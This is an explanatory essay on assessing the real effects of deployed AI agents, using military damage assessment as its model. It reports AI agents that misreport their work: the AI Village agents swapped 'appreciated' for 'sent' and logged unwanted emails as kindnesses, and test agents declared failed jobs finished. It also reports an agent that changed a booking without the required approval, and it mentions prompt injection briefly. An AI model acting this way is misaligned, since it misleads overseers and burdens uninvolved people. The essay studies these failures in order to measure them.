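# How to measure what deployed AI agents cause, with lessons from military damage assessment

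## The difference between an action and its effect

A deployed AI agent is an AI system in real use that takes actions through software, with little or no human approval of each step. It may send messages, change customer records, issue refunds or order parts. Most such agents are built around a language model, which by itself can only produce text; other software turns the text into actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) surveys agents at work in software, simulated worlds, robotics and laboratories. It divides any such system into four parts: the model, the "harness" (the software that supplies tools, memory and permissions), the environment in which the agent acts, and the person or institution that delegated the job. It places the people affected by the actions outside the system's boundary, because a person can bear the consequences of an action without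 having asked for it or operated anything.

Measurement becomes difficult at that boundary because software records what the agent did on the inside, but often nobody records what happens outside. *Execution* is carrying out an action, whatever the result. An *effect* is a difference the action made in the world, intended or not. For example, sending a payment reminder is execution. If the customer pays because of the reminder, that is an effect. It is also an effect if she borrows at a high rate to pay a bill she never owed.

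Armed forces have worked on the difference between an action and its effect since the First World War. After a crew bombs a factory far behind enemy lines, someone has to work out, often from photographs, what the bombs did. The military calls this battle damage assessment. Wartime claims of success have repeatedly proved wrong, and the procedures developed in response distinguish several things that "success" can mean. US forces still train on these procedures. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) teaches the Joint Chiefs of Staff's method over five days, and the US Marine Corps (2026) and the other services share a guide to assessing operations, whose current edition is from April.

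In both military damage assessment and the measurement of AI agents' effects, someone acts at a distance and then has to find out what happened. The two differ in other ways. An enemy has reasons to hide or fake damage, whereas a customer with a wrong bill will often complain. An attacker also sets out to break something, while the operator of an agent usually wants to get something done.

### Ten thousand disputes and four questions

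In this invented example, an electricity supplier uses an agent to handle billing disputes. The agent can read meter histories, post credits to accounts, write to customers and close cases. In one month it receives 10,000 disputes and reports that it resolved all of them. The supplier picks another 1,000 disputes at random and sends them to the staff who did this work before.

The figure of 10,000 establishes only that the agent reported 10,000 cases as resolved. Determining what the agent achieved requires answering four questions.

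1. Did the action take place? The agent may report a credit that the billing system rejected, or one that it never requested.
2. Did the result do its job? A credit can reach the right account and still be the wrong amount, or the same error can come back on the next bill.
3. Would it have happened anyway? Some billing errors disappear when the next meter reading arrives, and the staff would have settled many of the disputes themselves. What would have happened had the agent not acted is the *counterfactual*, and the 1,000 cases that went to the staff are there to show it.
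4. What else did the action do? The agent might post one customer's credit to a neighbour's account, or send so many confused people to a local advice charity that the charity has to turn others away. Harm of this sort, to people or systems that were not part of the agent's task, is *outside harm*.

The order of the questions matters because each depends on the answer to the one before. A credit that never reached the account cannot have fixed the bill, and there is little point in asking what made the bill correct until somebody has established that it is correct. Each of these answers can only reduce the number of successes attributed to the agent. The search for other consequences cannot start from the list of 10,000 disputes, because it has to include those who never filed one, such as the neighbour and the charity.

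### Three phases and a bridge

In US doctrine, battle damage assessment is an intelligence job and one part of a larger process called combat assessment. The other parts are judging the munitions (whether the planners picked the right weapon and fuse) and the mission (whether the operation served the commander's objectives). In *Combat Assessment*, Sopko, a US Air Force major, writes that the most common mistake among operators and intelligence staff is to confuse battle damage assessment with the whole process. Sopko wanted commanders to think harder about which of these questions they were asking.

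Battle damage assessment itself has three phases:

- Physical damage assessment estimates how much of the target the attack broke, from what analysts can see or read off an image.
- Functional damage assessment estimates how far the target has lost the ability to do its work, and how long the enemy will need to repair or replace it. A photograph seldom settles that, so analysts infer it from every source they have.
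- Target system assessment takes in everything the target belonged to, such as a rail network or an air defence, and estimates what the whole effort has done to it, relative to the objectives.

According to Masterson's *Using Assessment to Achieve Predictive Battlespace Awareness*, the physical estimate takes minutes to hours, the functional estimate takes 24 to 48 hours, and the target system estimate takes days to weeks. Commanders therefore get the physical estimate first, even though it is the furthest of the three from what they want to know.

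General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded Operation Desert Storm against Iraq in 1991, used a hypothetical bridge to explain the problem to his intelligence staff. If bombs brought down one of its four spans, he said, every vehicle that tried to cross would end up in the Euphrates, but the analysts would still call the bridge "only twenty-five percent damaged". Sopko tells the story as a case of missing standards, and it was one, but the analysts' figure would have been correct for physical damage. Functional damage would have been 100%, at least until engineers laid a temporary span.

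Schwarzkopf's bridge example can be extended with some invented details. In this version, the attack is meant to cut off supplies to an army south of the river. Four aircraft take off, reach the bridge on time and release their bombs at the assigned point, so the execution goes well. One span falls, and nothing can cross. But the trucks use a second bridge ten miles upstream, and the target system, which is the army's supply network, loses perhaps an hour's driving. The attack has failed to cut off the supplies, even though its target, the bridge, is completely out of use.

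A *measure of performance* shows whether a task went as planned. For the bridge, it might be the share of bombs that the crews released at the assigned point and time. A *measure of effectiveness* shows whether the task achieved its intended result. Here, the measure would be the tons of supplies reaching the army each day. Masterson summarizes the distinction as doing things right versus doing the right thing. The CIMIC Centre of Excellence, which advises NATO forces on working with civilians, frames effectiveness as the question "Are we on track to achieve the intended new system state"? Its measure of performance covers only whether someone completed the action.

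Now suppose there is no second bridge and the tonnage falls. The measure of effectiveness would indicate success, but it would do the same if the army had already ordered its convoys to halt, in which case the supplies would have stopped even with the bridge intact. The bridge may also have carried a town's water main, and counting trucks or tons would not reveal that loss. Doctrine partly covers this, because the definition of physical damage assessment that Sopko gives includes collateral damage. But none of the three definitions calls for a comparison with what would have happened without the attack.

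In real operations, physical damage and military effect have diverged in both directions. In June 1966 US aircraft bombed a petroleum store just north of Hanoi. Damage assessments for that phase of the campaign estimated that North Vietnam had lost 70% of its petroleum storage capacity, but Sopko notes that losses of this kind did little to reduce the North's ability to fight in the South. Masterson describes the opposite case from Desert Storm, in which a US ground commander saw a larger Iraqi force massing to attack and called for air support. The only aircraft that could arrive in time were B-52 bombers with munitions unsuited to armour. They bombed the coordinates they received, and later images showed craters all over the desert but no destroyed vehicles. The damage assessment was "no apparent damage". But the Iraqi force had turned back without engaging, and the ground commander judged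 the mission a success.

That judgment was probably right, but the evidence for it is that the retreat came after the bombs. Masterson offers no way to rule out another reason for the retreat.

For the billing agent, the closest equivalent of physical damage is a change in a record, such as a credit added to an account. The equivalent of function is whether the customer now has a correct bill. The wider system is the supplier's billing as a whole, where a credit that settles one dispute doesn't fix the faulty meter that will cause the next. "Disputes closed within five days" would be a measure of performance, and "disputed bills that are correct three months later" a measure of effectiveness. The 10,000 reported resolutions measure performance, though the word "resolved" makes them easy to mistake for a measure of effectiveness.

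### What a log contains and where it ends

Most of what an operator learns about an agent's work comes from its log. Many agents act through programming interfaces, which let one program make requests of another in a defined way. Each request names an operation and supplies the details. The receiving program can check who sent the request and whether it is well formed, record it, and return a structured reply. Zhu and Cai consider this the most legible way for an agent to act. For one billing dispute, the log might show, with a time for each entry, that the agent fetched twelve months of meter readings; asked the billing system to post a credit and got the reply "accepted"; passed an email to the mail server and got the reply "queued"; and set the case to "resolved" and added a two-line summary.

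Other agents use a mouse and keyboard because the software they need has no usable programming interface. The record consists of clicks and screenshots, and what a click did depends on which window was in front and what had finished loading.

The entries in such a log come from different sources. The billing system produced "accepted", but the agent itself produced "resolved" and the summary, so those are the agent's own account of the work being assessed. Even the best entries record only a reply from some piece of software. "Accepted" means that the billing system took the request, but the amount may still be wrong. "Queued" means that the mail server has the message. The log can't show whether the customer opens the message, understands it and stops worrying about her bill, because the supplier has no software running in her home.

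An operator can log only the programs it runs and whatever other organisations' programs send back. Better standards for connecting agents do not remove this limit. Zhu and Cai examine two such standards, the Model Context Protocol, which links agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents hand tasks to one another. Under both, a status of "completed" does not establish that the world is in the state the delegator wanted.

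### What monitoring covers at present

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes what organisations track once an AI system is in use and the obstacles they face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in March as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 participants. (Those figures add up to 216, but elsewhere the report gives a total of over 250.) The team also reviewed 87 papers, none later than June 2025. They sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column below applies each category to the invented supplier.

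| Category | What it tracks | For the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of disputes in which the agent applies the right tariff |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Hours of downtime, seconds per case |
| Human factors | Quality of outputs, and transparency to the people who use the system | Whether customers can follow the agent's letters |
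| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Complaints with hidden instructions to grant a credit |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether replies meet the regulator's deadlines |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties of the system with wide consequences downstream | Whether its errors fall mainly on poorer households |

To keep the work manageable, Rao and colleagues limit it to measuring "an AI system and immediate interacting components", which excludes societal indicators, economic trends and the spread of AI models. That limit is reasonable for a report on monitoring *systems*, but it leaves out a large share of effects. The billing database is an immediate component, and the customer who writes to the agent arguably is too, but her bank and the advice charity are not. On a strict reading, even the category of large-scale impacts covers measuring the properties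 of a system that have wide impacts, not the impacts themselves. One participant asked which externalities anyone could monitor from the system at all, and what that would miss.

The workshops and papers also show that records are incomplete even well inside the boundary. An agent's work may pass through many machines, each with its own log, and operators struggle to combine the logs into one account. One participant said of other companies' applications that "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data". Employees ask AI services work questions from personal accounts, which their employer can't see. Privacy law can stop a company from sharing activity logs even when they exist. Databases of AI incidents record individual cases, so they can miss a harm that affects thousands of people slightly, because no one person has much to report.

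Because logs are plentiful, it is tempting to search them even when the answer is likely to be elsewhere. Participants called this the streetlight effect. Their remarks come from notes that the hosts took at unrecorded meetings. The notes show what problems practitioners were running into in the first half of 2025, but not how common those problems were.

Zhu and Cai, whose survey takes in work up to the end of August 2026, come at the same gap from the side of testing. "Outcome verification is the missing middle", runs the heading of their discussion. The evaluations they examined look at one of two ends: whether the model chose a plausible action, or whether the final state of the task matched the test's criterion. Safe delegation, they argue, needs a whole chain of conditions in between:

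1. The system interprets the request correctly.
2. The person who makes the request has the authority to make it.
3. The rules in force at that moment permit each action.
4. The environment carries out the action in the way the agent assumed.
5. Somebody observes the final state and any important side effects.
6. A failure sets off containment or recovery.

An agent's explanation of its own work, however fluent, doesn't verify any of these links. A sound link also doesn't make up for a broken one. If a former tenant disputes the current tenant's bill, the agent may calculate the credit correctly and still be wrong to post it.

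Zhu and Cai describe their survey as a critical review of representative work, and they don't estimate how many evaluations skip the intermediate links. But they give a reason to expect the gap to last. Testers commonly run agents on a copy of a website or database that they can reset after each attempt. The copy lets them check the final state exactly, and some tests do that well. But it has no customers, so nobody appeals a decision, loses access to an account or is affected without being part of the task. A good score on the copy is evidence about the agent's competence, but evidence about the missing links has to come from live use.

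For reporting, they propose only that evaluators count four kinds of outcome separately: those the agent attempted, those it technically completed, those that complied with policy, and those that somebody outside the system verified. The supplier's single number, 10,000, so far rests on the agent's report alone, so the supplier cannot yet count those outcomes as technically completed, let alone verified.

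Even a full set of columns would leave out one of the four questions, because the chain has no link for what would have happened anyway. The definitions of the three military phases and the six NIST categories also lack this comparison. The supplier could satisfy every condition on Zhu and Cai's list for all 10,000 disputes and still not know whether its customers were better off than if the old staff had handled them. Only the 1,000 cases it kept back from the agent provide evidence on that question.

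## Write down the intended effect before deployment

The 1,000 disputes that went to the supplier's old staff are useful only if somebody has decided what to compare. The agent marks every case "resolved". If the staff also mark a case resolved when they finish it, both groups will score close to 100%, and the supplier will learn nothing about the customers' bills.

The supplier should choose a better measure before the agent starts work, when nobody knows which measure will make the results look good. DeWees argued in *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem* (2018) that when people have to say what effect a military action had, they tend to answer the easier question of what they or their boss want the effect to be. Writing down the intended effect in advance doesn't prevent this, but it gives a sceptical colleague a way to catch it.

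### Five things to settle

A goal such as "settle billing disputes quickly and fairly" is too vague, because almost any month's results could be read as meeting it. To make it testable, the supplier has to state who or what should change, by how much, by when, where the change would show, and what observation would count as failure. The table lists these details for "dispute closed" and for a better statement of the intended effect, that the bill is correct and the customer raises no new dispute within 60 days.

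| | "Dispute closed" | Correct bill, no new dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what should change | The status of the case | The customer's bill, if it was wrong |
| By how much | From "open" to "closed" | To the amount that the meter readings and tariff give, in at least 8,500 of the 10,000 disputes |
| By when | Five days after the complaint | 60 days after the agent closes the case |
| Where it would show | The agent's log | A fresh calculation of the bill, and every channel through which customers complain |
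| What counts as failure | A case still open | For one case, a wrong bill or a new dispute; for the agent, fewer than 8,500 successes or a lower share than the staff achieve |

"Dispute closed" only repeats the agent's own report. The better statement depends on things the agent doesn't control.

The intended effect needs both parts, a correct bill and no new dispute. Some customers give up and pay a wrong bill, so the absence of a new dispute proves little by itself. Other customers were mistaken from the start, so their bills should stay as they are, but they need an explanation good enough that they don't write in again. A few people will raise a new dispute about something unrelated. These disputes will count against the agent unfairly, but they will occur at about the same rate among the 1,000 customers handled by staff.

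The 60-day wait covers two more monthly bills, where a recurring error would probably show up. Waiting three months would catch more of these errors, but the agent would handle another 10,000 disputes in the extra month.

### Planning backwards from effects

The US military used the term *effects-based operations* for planning that starts from the desired result and works back to the action. Air planners used this approach against Iraq in 1991, when they judged attacks on air-defence control centres by whether the centres still functioned, regardless of damage to the buildings. Under later Air Force doctrine, planners were to begin with the end state and work out which effects would bring it about before choosing the means.

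In 2008, General James Mattis, who headed US Joint Forces Command, ended his command's use of effects-based operations, a method that plans back from distant effects. In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, he argues that nobody can accurately predict what an action will lead to, because any theatre of war contains an infinite number of variables and the enemy has free will and adapts. He argues that the method needs such predictions, and that a headquarters that believes in it will keep demanding more information and issuing more detailed orders. He lists nine criticisms from the Army, the Marine Corps and others, beginning with "a level of unachievable predictability".

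Mattis's main evidence against the method is Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah, in which Israeli officers reportedly could not understand orders written in the new vocabulary. But he acknowledges that Israel's forces did badly for several reasons, so the war by itself is weak evidence against the method. He also accepts that the method works for "closed systems" such as power grids and railways, where planners can measure effects, and he keeps the practice of periodically assessing progress toward objectives.

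Jeffrey Hukill, a retired Air Force officer, replied in Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) that the original idea never included a promise of complete predictability. He quotes Air Force doctrine, which said that anticipating outcomes "can never be a perfect science in a world of complex systems". He blames Joint Forces Command itself for bundling the idea, over the Air Force's objections, with two analytical tools that were supposed to make outcomes predictable. The Air Force never gave up the approach. Five years later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* reported that forthcoming doctrine would again endorse it.

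Both men may be right, since Mattis was describing what officers were learning and Hukill was describing what the manuals contained. Hukill admits that doctrine did not explain the concept properly until 2004, after a decade in which everyone had taught their own version.

Much of the objection doesn't apply to measurement, because measurement happens after the action. A supplier with no idea how its customers will react can still count the correct bills on day 60. The 8,500 in its statement is a pass mark, and a lower count would show that the deployment didn't achieve its intended effect.

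Some of Mattis's objection does apply to AI agents. He thought it hard to *assess*, as well as predict, how physical actions change behaviour, because people respond to many things at once. Calculating a bill is close to a closed system, but the customer's behaviour is not, and her silence on day 60 could mean she is satisfied or has given up. Measuring effects also takes staff and adds to the demand for information that Mattis complained of. A statement written before deployment will also leave out any effects that nobody thought of.

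### Too many indicators and no theory

Demand for metrics became excessive during the war in Afghanistan. War on the Rocks' *Are We Winning Yet?* reports that in 2009 someone offered a conference organiser a drive containing 47 terabytes of "metrics" on the war.

Jonathan Schroden, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, had worked for five years on assessments for Iraq, Afghanistan and several US commands. *Why Operations Assessments Fail* (Schroden, 2011) describes a NATO conference where participants listed more than twenty separate assessments of the Afghan campaign. In 2010 alone, Schroden was invited to three conferences meant to produce a better list of metrics, but doubted that a better list was the answer. Critics had also complained about the metrics used in Iraq, and if the right metrics were all that was missing, somebody would probably have found them.

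Schroden blames a cycle in which vague manuals produce untrained assessors, who produce poor assessments, which commanders learn to ignore, so they don't press for better manuals. He recommended that the military stop all operations assessments until someone broke the cycle.

Stephen Downes-Martin of the Naval War College saw how teams chose what to measure during six weeks in Afghanistan in 2010. Some teams collected everything they could think of "just in case". Others dropped data that was hard to collect, without checking whether it mattered or telling the commander. One staff had taken its metrics "from a book or paper", borrowed more from Iraq and added a few of its own. At a workshop in Washington, someone proposed child mortality as a metric and, when asked how it related to counterinsurgency, answered that "Afghan families care about their children."

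Nobody in the room could explain why that was wrong, because nobody had a theory connecting any of the metrics to the goal of an Afghan government that could hold an area after foreign troops left. Downes-Martin (2011), in *Operations Assessment in Afghanistan Is Broken*, compares the assessors to Robert Norton, a gunner who published on artillery in 1628. Norton could weigh the ball and the powder and measure the angle of the barrel, but he couldn't use those numbers to work out where the shot would land, because Newton had not yet worked out the laws of motion.

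The suggested remedy is to ask of each objective, "Why is this important?", and to repeat the question for each answer until the chain reaches the end state. Metrics are then drawn from the chain, and any indicator that has no place in it can be dropped. For the supplier, closing cases within five days matters because customers get an answer before the next bill, and that matters because the bill can still include any correction. The average length of the agent's emails is easy to get from the log but probably has no place in the chain.

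### What happens when colours become numbers

Commanders wanted the result on one page, so staffs graded each district on a five-level colour scale. A region's overall grade tended to equal the average of its grades for security, governance and development. But the levels are only ranks, and the scale doesn't define how much better level 5 is than level 4, so averaging them isn't meaningful. Downes-Martin illustrates the problem with military pay grades. A brigadier general is grade 7, a major 4 and a captain 3, but a major and a captain don't add up to a brigadier general.

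Two invented districts show the damage. The last column codes the top level as 10 instead of 5, which doesn't change the order of the levels.

| | Security | Governance | Average, top level coded 5 | Average, top level coded 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District A | Level 5 | Level 1 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| District B | Level 3 | Level 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

District B is ahead under the usual codes, but switching to the other codes puts District A ahead, even though nothing in either district has changed. The averages therefore can't show which district is doing better. They also hide that District A has almost no working government.

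Averages of genuine quantities can mislead in a similar way. An assessment reported the Afghan police as "nearly 100 percent filled" when there were too many patrolmen and too few officers and sergeants. A district split evenly between supporters of the government and of the insurgency averaged out as neutral, or "on the fence".

Some of the dashboards also had no way to record that a trend was unknown. One that Downes-Martin saw had boxes only for "improving", "static" and "declining". The officer in charge explained that "the military does not like to admit we do not know". District polls had a margin of error of at least ten percentage points either way, so by the article's rule of thumb, a figure had to move about 20 points before anyone could claim a trend. For two independent random samples the threshold is nearer 14, but Downes-Martin suspected that the real errors were much larger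 than the stated ones.

Ben Connable reached a similar conclusion in a longer RAND study, *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012). It examines centralised, quantitative assessment in Afghanistan and in Vietnam, a war known for its body counts, and proposes "contextual assessment" instead. All three critics wanted less aggregation, and Schroden and Downes-Martin also wanted written arguments that draw on both numbers and judgment.

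That advice only partly suits the supplier. In 2011, none of Afghanistan's about 400 districts had a final outcome to learn from, whereas the supplier gets 10,000 outcomes a month, each within 60 days, so it has good reason to count them. It still shouldn't combine "accuracy 4 out of 5" and "courtesy 2 out of 5" into an overall 3.

### 157 acts of kindness

The AI Village is a public experiment, run by the non-profit Sage, in which AI agents pursue a shared goal with little supervision. The agents are built on models from several companies, and each has a computer and an email account. On 22 December 2025, ten agents received the goal of doing as many "random acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week.

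Parts of the goal were well drafted. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own account, reproduces the kickoff message, which told the agents that an act would count only if they got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it. The agents counted sent emails instead. They wrote thank-you notes to programmers, educators and craft bloggers who had never heard of them. They checked each note with a routine they called "Law M", which meant seeing Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then finding the email in the Sent folder. They had counted 118 "verified" acts by Christmas Eve and 157 by the next day.

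The account records one warm reply, from the owner of a chair-caning business. The programmer Dan Abramov wrote that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'". Guido van Rossum, who created Python, wrote "Stop." The score was therefore about 1 under the rule in the kickoff message. An AI model wrote the narrative part of the account, and AI Digest warns that it might contain inaccuracies, so the exact tallies may be wrong.

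Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go, complained on social media. "I can't remember the last time I was this angry," he wrote. The blogger and programmer Simon Willison then extracted the agents' transcripts from the project's website. He shows in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025) that the agent had logged the email to Pike as "Act #3 COMPLETE", citing a Sent folder that had gone from 58 messages to 59. The higher count was good evidence that the email had gone out, but it was no evidence that sending it was kind.

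AI Digest's story of the week doesn't mention Pike. An agent watching its inbox would not have seen his post, so an effect statement has to list the places where a bad result would appear. The kickoff message also didn't say what would count as failure, such as a recipient asking the agents to stop. The agents took silence as encouragement and kept sending.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told the agents to stop emailing strangers and admitted that the reception had been "more negative than we would have predicted". This didn't need a prediction, because some of the agents had already sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks that autumn, most of which contained factual errors. Binksmith conceded that the instruction should probably have come then.

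### Contracts that allow for missing evidence

Most recipients of the thank-you notes never answered. They may have been pleased or annoyed, or the note may have gone to their spam folder. The kickoff rule rightly did not count silence as a success, but silence isn't proof of annoyance either, so a good record would put non-replies in their own category.

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, builds that separation into a written contract for agents. Programmers have long attached "contracts" to pieces of software, stating what must be true before the code runs and what it guarantees afterwards. Song's version for agents has five parts:

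- the context, including the evidence that the agent must have and the authority of the person asking
- the requests the contract covers
- the set of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining to decide or passing the case to a person
- a procedure for reaching a verdict of pass, fail or indeterminate
- limits on time, cost and tool use, along with outright prohibitions

For each required piece of evidence, the system records whether it found a value, searched successfully and found nothing, failed to complete the search, or got something out of date. If the billing agent's database search for earlier complaints times out, the agent can't proceed as though there were none. It has to name what is missing and then hold off or escalate. After deployment, the operator compares every run with the contract and leaves a case unassessed when the evidence is insufficient. Song applies the same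 rule to what the user sees, since a system that returns "insufficient evidence" may still show a green card reading "Confirmed", a defect the Afghan dashboard shared.

Another of Song's rules is that a component that optimises an agent may not change the criteria for its own score. This rule would have helped in the AI Village, where the agents changed their success criterion from "appreciated" to "sent" and nobody corrected them for three days.

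Song acknowledges that neither of the paper's two case studies is a controlled experiment, so the case for the method rests on its reasoning. Bhardwaj's earlier proposal, *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, has been tried on several models, but according to Song it doesn't distinguish missing evidence from a confirmed negative. Song's contract also mostly governs the agent's conduct. It has one line for the intended business outcome and doesn't require anyone to check weeks later whether that outcome occurred. The supplier would have to add its 60-day statement itself.

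The supplier would also have to decide how to count cases it can't assess. Suppose that on day 60, out of every 100 disputes, 83 meet the statement, 11 fail, and 6 can't be judged because there is no meter reading. Song's contract leaves indeterminate cases out of the calculation for quality rules and reports them separately. Under that rule, the supplier's score is 83 out of 94, or 88%, which is above its pass mark of 85%. But if all six bills are wrong, the score is 83% and the agent has failed. The supplier shouldn't assume that the six resemble the rest, because a faulty meter can cause both a missing reading and a wrong bill.

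## Check that the reported action took place

The supplier must wait 60 days to judge whether a dispute ended well, but it can learn much sooner whether the agent did what it reported. If the agent's summary of a case reads "credited £38.20", someone can open the customer's account and look for the credit. This is a *state check*, which compares an agent's report with the record or object the agent was supposed to change.

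People skip this step because the report usually comes from whoever was closest to the action, and they have no obvious reason to lie. For the first two years of the Second World War, Britain relied on its bomber crews' reports of what they had bombed.

### One bomber in three

When the Second World War began, RAF Bomber Command had no real way to find out what its raids achieved. None of the warring countries had learned to use aerial photography effectively for intelligence before the war, as Rauch (2002) explains in *Assessing Airpower's Effects*. Bomber Command recorded the target each crew said it had bombed, but an honest crew could be wrong because finding a town at night was very hard.

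The Air Ministry wanted to verify the crews' claims, and by 1941 the RAF was fitting bombers with cameras that took a picture when the bombs dropped. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's chief scientific adviser, asked David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet Secretariat, to compare the pictures with the claims. Butt examined about 650 photographs (633 by another account) from 100 raids between 2 June and 25 July 1941. In his report of 18 August, he concluded that about one in three of the aircraft credited with attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

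That is a lenient standard. A circle with a five-mile radius covers nearly 80 square miles, so a crew could meet the standard by bombing fields well outside the town.

| Aircraft credited with attacking | Share that came within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | One in three |
| French ports | Two in three |
| Germany as a whole | One in four |
| The Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre | One in ten |
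| Any target, full moon | Two in five |
| Any target, new moon | One in fifteen |

Crews were six times as likely to come within five miles of the target under a full moon as under a new one. This is what we would expect if crews were getting lost in the dark, which is a reason to trust the photographs. The crews' reports did not show the problem, since every aircraft in the table was recorded as having attacked.

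The overall figure also depends on where the RAF sent its bombers. If they had all gone to French ports, the share that came within five miles of their targets would have doubled without any crew navigating better.

The one-in-three figure leaves out bombers that turned back or never found anything to attack. Of all the aircraft that set out, about one in five came within five miles of the target. Fandom's *Butt Report* and other sources give a figure of 5%, but this is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. If a third of the aircraft that claimed an attack came within five miles, 5% of the total would mean that only about one bomber in seven claimed an attack.

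Senior RAF commanders called the statistics faulty and commissioned another report. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, pointed out that the weather over Germany had been very poor in June and July, and that Butt had covered only a tenth of Bomber Command's sorties. The weather may explain why crews missed, but they had still reported attacking. A tenth can be enough, since 650 photographs drawn at random would give a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The real margin was wider because photographs from the same raid share the same weather, but it would have to be several times wider to explain the gap between the crews' reports and the photographs.

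A better objection is that the photographs weren't a random sample, since only aircraft with cameras could take them. The true figure was worse than one in three if squadrons gave the cameras to their best crews, and better if they gave them to novices. Postwar studies favour Butt. They found that 49% of the bombs Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country, and those months came before the bad weather that Portal blamed.

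Churchill wrote to Portal that "perhaps three-quarters of our bombs go astray". Bomber Command set up an operational research section in 1941. The RAF's *Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* covers the assessment of bombing efficiency and the radio aids Gee and Oboe, which helped crews navigate. From August 1942, Pathfinder squadrons marked targets with flares for the other bombers to aim at.

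Improvement was slow. According to the Canadian official history, the results of eight raids on German cities in April 1942 were "every bit as bad as before", and bombing photographs rarely showed the target. By then Britain was also choosing targets that were easier to hit. A directive of February 1942 called for area bombing, and in March Cherwell proposed destroying civilian housing in Germany's largest cities.

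### Errors in the check itself

Photographs could mislead too. Pictures taken during a raid were often "unduly gratifying", as one interpreter quoted by Rauch put it, because fire and smoke suggested more damage than there was. Later pictures showed less damage than there was. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey compared the interpreters' estimates with the damage on the ground and found hidden damage at every type of target. Interpreters had reported only what another interpreter could see, as their rule required, so they missed things such as broken water lines and electric cables. Butt's question was easier because he needed to know only where an aircraft had been, not what its bombs had done.

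A check can also come too late. During its 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, NATO counted the Serbian tanks and guns it had destroyed. Investigators who searched the ground afterwards found far fewer wrecks, and NATO's revised count was still well above what they found. Serbian forces had set out decoys, and a pilot who hit one could report a destroyed tank in good faith. But Serbian troops might also have removed real wrecks before the investigators arrived. Counting wrecks could not settle how many tanks NATO had destroyed, because investigators could not tell a tank that was never hit from one that was destroyed and then removed.

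### Agent runs that looked finished

Computer records are easier to check than bomb craters, and researchers can create the records themselves so that they know what a correct result looks like. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test environment that works this way, to run 18 AI models through 507 business workflows, 20 times each. The workflows come from five invented organisations, including a retailer, a car insurer and a bank's internal help desk. Each workflow starts with a fixed set of records, a company policy, a set of software tools and a simulated user who answers the agent's questions.

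When a run ends, software compares the database with the one a correct run would have left. The agent can use any steps to reach that result, but it fails if a change is wrong, missing or extra. In 30 of the workflows, a language model also checks whether the agent's final message meets a specific requirement, such as not disclosing confidential information.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty, as the traveller would discover at check-in.

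Claude Opus 5, the best of the 18 models, got the right result in 66.5% of its runs. Li and colleagues then asked how many failures an operator could have spotted without looking at the database. They took 121,680 runs by 12 of the models, of which 79,853 had failed, and applied three increasingly strict tests to the failures:

- In 84.9%, the agent declared the job done and asked no further question.
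- In 80.9%, it had also used at least one tool that changes records.
- In 67.2%, the last reply from a tool also contained no explicit error.

So about two in three failed runs looked finished. The strictest test checked only the last tool reply, and a search of the whole log would have found more problems. Across the models, about 80% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. But such a search would also have to separate these from errors that the agent noticed and repaired.

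An operator needs the reverse figure, which is the share of finished-looking runs that failed. The published counts include 53,697 failures that looked finished and 41,827 successes. Even if every success also looked finished, that share is at least 56%. It is high partly because the 12 models included weak ones, and it would be lower for the best models.

The databases showed what had gone wrong. A field held the wrong value in 78% of the failures, the agent had made an unwanted extra change in 43%, and a required change was missing in 25%. (One run can have several faults.)

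A model that completes a workflow correctly once may fail on another attempt. Kimi-K3 completed 476 of the 507 workflows at least once but only 68 on all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 completed 401 at least once and 241 every time. An operator who sees the right record after one trial before launch and then stops checking could therefore be badly misled.

The ThinkingBox tasks are synthetic, and Li and colleagues don't claim that they represent office work in general. For 477 of them, the verdict doesn't depend on what the agent told the user, so an agent can make the right change, misreport it and still pass.

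ThinkingBox compares the records with the correct result, whereas a state check compares them with the agent's report. A report can be accurate even when the action was wrong. In Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a traveller asks to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B made the switch without approval and told the traveller it was done. That report was true, so a state check would have passed it. The supplier needs a separate check for whether its agent's credits were allowed and correct.

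### When the agent checks its own work

Sometimes an agent can't determine whether its action took place. Suppose the billing system posts a credit but its reply gets lost. The agent gets only a timeout, as it would if the credit had never gone through. If it tries again, it may credit the customer twice, and if it doesn't, the customer may get nothing. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, argues that better reasoning can't guarantee the right choice, because the agent lacks the information that separates the two cases. The tool has to supply that information or make a second attempt harmless, for instance by ignoring a request it has already processed.

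Wang tested several such remedies with three models. In the experiment on final claims, Wang sometimes made the tool report success when the change had not happened, or failure when it had. The two runs in each of the 144 matched pairs had the same model, task, starting records and fault, but only one let the agent check the end state against authoritative evidence.

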